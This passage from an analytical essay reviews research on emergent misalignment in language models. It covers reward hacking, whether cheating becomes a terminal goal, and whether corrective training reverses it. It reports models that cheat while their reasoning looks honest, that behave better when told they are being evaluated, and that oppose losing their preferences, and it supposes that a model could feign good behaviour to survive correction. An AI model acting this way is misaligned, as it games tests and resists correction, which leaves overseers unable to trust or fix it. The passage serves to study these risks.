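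The problem is smaller when training is closer to reinforcement learning, the kind that produces reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and often writes out its reasoning first. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's false answers to trivia questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt reappeared. When it trained on its own false answers instead, the rate fell to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misconduct. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training reduced the rate further, to 3.1%. These experiments only approximate reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much misconduct remains in Anthropic's models.

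A winner whose ruthlessness depended on reminders of competition could behave humanely for years and become ruthless again when a new rival appeared. Testing it only in quiet conditions after the race would be misleading. To find out whether Alder has stopped being ruthless, an observer should watch what it does when a small competitor announces a surprising result.

### Do these tests measure terminal goals?

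The evaluations measure conduct, and several different changes in the model could produce the same conduct. The model may have learned a few tricks that it uses wherever they fit. It may have come to want high scores for their own sake, as Mill's miser wants money. Or it may have started to act like a bad character, with no particular interest in scores. These explanations lead to different predictions.

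| What the model learned | In a task with an unfamiliar flaw in its scoring | When asked for advice, with nothing to gain | When honesty earns the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of tricks | Usually does the task | Answers normally | Is honest |
| To want high scores | Looks for the flaw | Answers normally | Is honest |
| To act like a bad character | May cheat | May give harmful advice | May deceive anyway |

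Betley and colleagues' model fits the last row best. Praising Nazis doesn't help anyone write code or win anything, so it is neither a racing strategy nor an obvious sign of wanting to win. If emergent misalignment usually takes this form, training can change a model without turning its means into an end. In the same way, years of cutting corners could make Alder's director cruel rather than fond of winning.

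*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence for this interpretation. It identifies patterns of activity inside a model that are linked to misaligned characters and help to cause the misconduct. However, a character is not quite a terminal goal. An actor can play a murderer well without wanting anyone dead, and a model could likewise produce what a villain would say without pursuing a villain's aims from one task to the next.

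Golechha and colleagues' models fit the last row less well. They rarely gave harmful answers to simple questions, but misbehaved much more in scenarios where misbehaving could benefit them. They may have acquired the goal of gaining influence, or those scenarios may strongly suggest a story in which an AI betrays someone. Giving a model the same opportunity to misbehave without the benefit would help distinguish these explanations.

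A more direct way to look for terminal goals is to ask a model to compare outcomes and check which it values only as means. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with language models that had not learned to cheat. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and used the answers to estimate how much it valued each outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues then built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In one, the good ending had a 70% chance of following the first situation and a 20% chance of following the second. If a model values the good ending at 1, the bad ending at 0, and the starting situations only for the endings they lead to, it should value those situations at 0.7 and 0.2. The preferences of larger models fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was poor when the researchers replaced the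 chances with unrealistic ones, so the method does not find the pattern everywhere.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether racing had become an end in itself. Suppose Alder starts either ahead or behind, and either finds a cure or doesn't. With the same chances as before, a model that cares only about the cure should value being ahead at 0.7. If it values being ahead at 0.9, the extra 0.2 must come from something other than this cure, perhaps a desire to be ahead for its own sake or a belief that the leader will also be able to cure other diseases. The researchers would have to rule out such further benefits, then compare the model's answers before and after it learned to cheat.

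The method relies on models' stated preferences, and *Shallow Beliefs* gives a reason to distrust these. The models in that paper expressed a consistent opinion that failed to predict how training would affect them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option they had valued most highly in a little over 60% of cases, so their stated preferences were informative but often failed to predict their choices.

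Written reasoning may not reveal the motive either. Some of Golechha and colleagues' models reasoned as if honestly trying to solve a problem, then cheated in the answer they submitted. This happened more often when training penalised them for departing too far from the original model. The penalty may have preserved the original reasoning style while conduct changed, but the researchers compared too few runs to be confident that it was the cause.

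Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their more misaligned models that it was being evaluated, its misconduct fell more than when they told it to act ethically. They tested only two models this way and regard the result as uncertain. If it is right, a clean score could mean either that the model had not changed or that it had changed and recognised the test.

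Researchers can get around some of these problems by combining methods. They can look inside a model for a pattern that might represent a motive, strengthen or weaken that pattern, and see whether the model's choices change as they would if it did. They can also test which of two possible motives guides a model, for example by making it choose between a high score and a good result for the user. None of the experiments described here did all of this with a model that had learned to cheat. The experiments show that misconduct can spread beyond the task in which it was rewarded, but they don't show whether the model has gained new goals.

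### Whether further training reverses the change

Several studies report that training on good examples removes most of the misconduct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 kinds of harmful training with 12 kinds of corrective training. After most kinds of correction, models gave few misaligned answers, whichever harmful training came first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on correct examples also reduced the internal activity most closely linked to the misconduct, which suggests that the correction changed more than the wording of the answers.

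Some reports of models recovering very quickly from misalignment were probably mistaken. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the model had apparently responded to length as well as content. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again.

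Training can sometimes correct bad conduct without teaching good conduct directly. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training models to recognise their own writing reversed the effects of three harmful datasets, all of which had weakened that ability. Training on another skill helped only with the two datasets that had weakened that skill. This suggests that the correction worked by repairing damage from the harmful training. It also fits the idea that emergent misalignment involves a change in how a model represents itself, though self-recognition is a narrow measure of that.

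Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of why such changes are reversible. Let p be the probability that a model gives a good answer. In the simplest version of their theory, a small amount of training changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (R + D), where R = (1 − p)C₋ − pC₊.

D is the pull of the training examples, which is positive if they favour good answers. R is a rebound that comes from the model's existing tendencies. C₊ measures how concentrated the model's good answers are on a few word choices, and C₋ does the same for its bad answers. C₊ and C₋ are each the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, so each is 1 if the model always chooses the same word and 0.1 if it is equally likely to choose any of ten.

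If C₊ and C₋ are both 0.2, the rebound is −0.18 for a model that gives good answers 95% of the time and +0.18 for one that does so 5% of the time, so it pushes both towards the middle. If the second model's misconduct is very repetitive, with C₋ at 0.5, its rebound rises to about +0.47. According to this theory, narrow misconduct should be easier to reverse than varied misconduct. The rebound operates only during further training, so a model doesn't recover just because the cheating has stopped.

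Huang and colleagues also found that when a model learns to behave well and then loses the habit, it relearns it faster than it first learned it. If the same holds for a racer, humane conduct from before the race could return fairly easily. The formula treats good and bad answers alike, so ruthlessness might also return quickly if the race began again, though this is only an inference from the theory.

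Safety training may also fail to carry over from one kind of situation to another. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team gave their cheating models safety training based on ordinary conversations. This eliminated misconduct in conversations, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained in tests where the models carried out tasks on their own. A developer that checked only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

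Developers can also return to a copy of the model saved before it learned to cheat, an option that people lack. This certainly removes the change, but it also removes anything useful the model learned afterwards. A developer in a close race might lose months of progress this way, so it might prefer corrective training even if that were less reliable.

All of these remedies depend on someone outside the model noticing the change and still wanting to undo it, and the model might not cooperate. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, and larger models were more opposed to losing the preferences they held strongly. The researchers stress that this doesn't show present models actively resisting correction. But a capable model that wanted to keep a new goal could behave well throughout corrective training, and its developer might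 then end the training too early.
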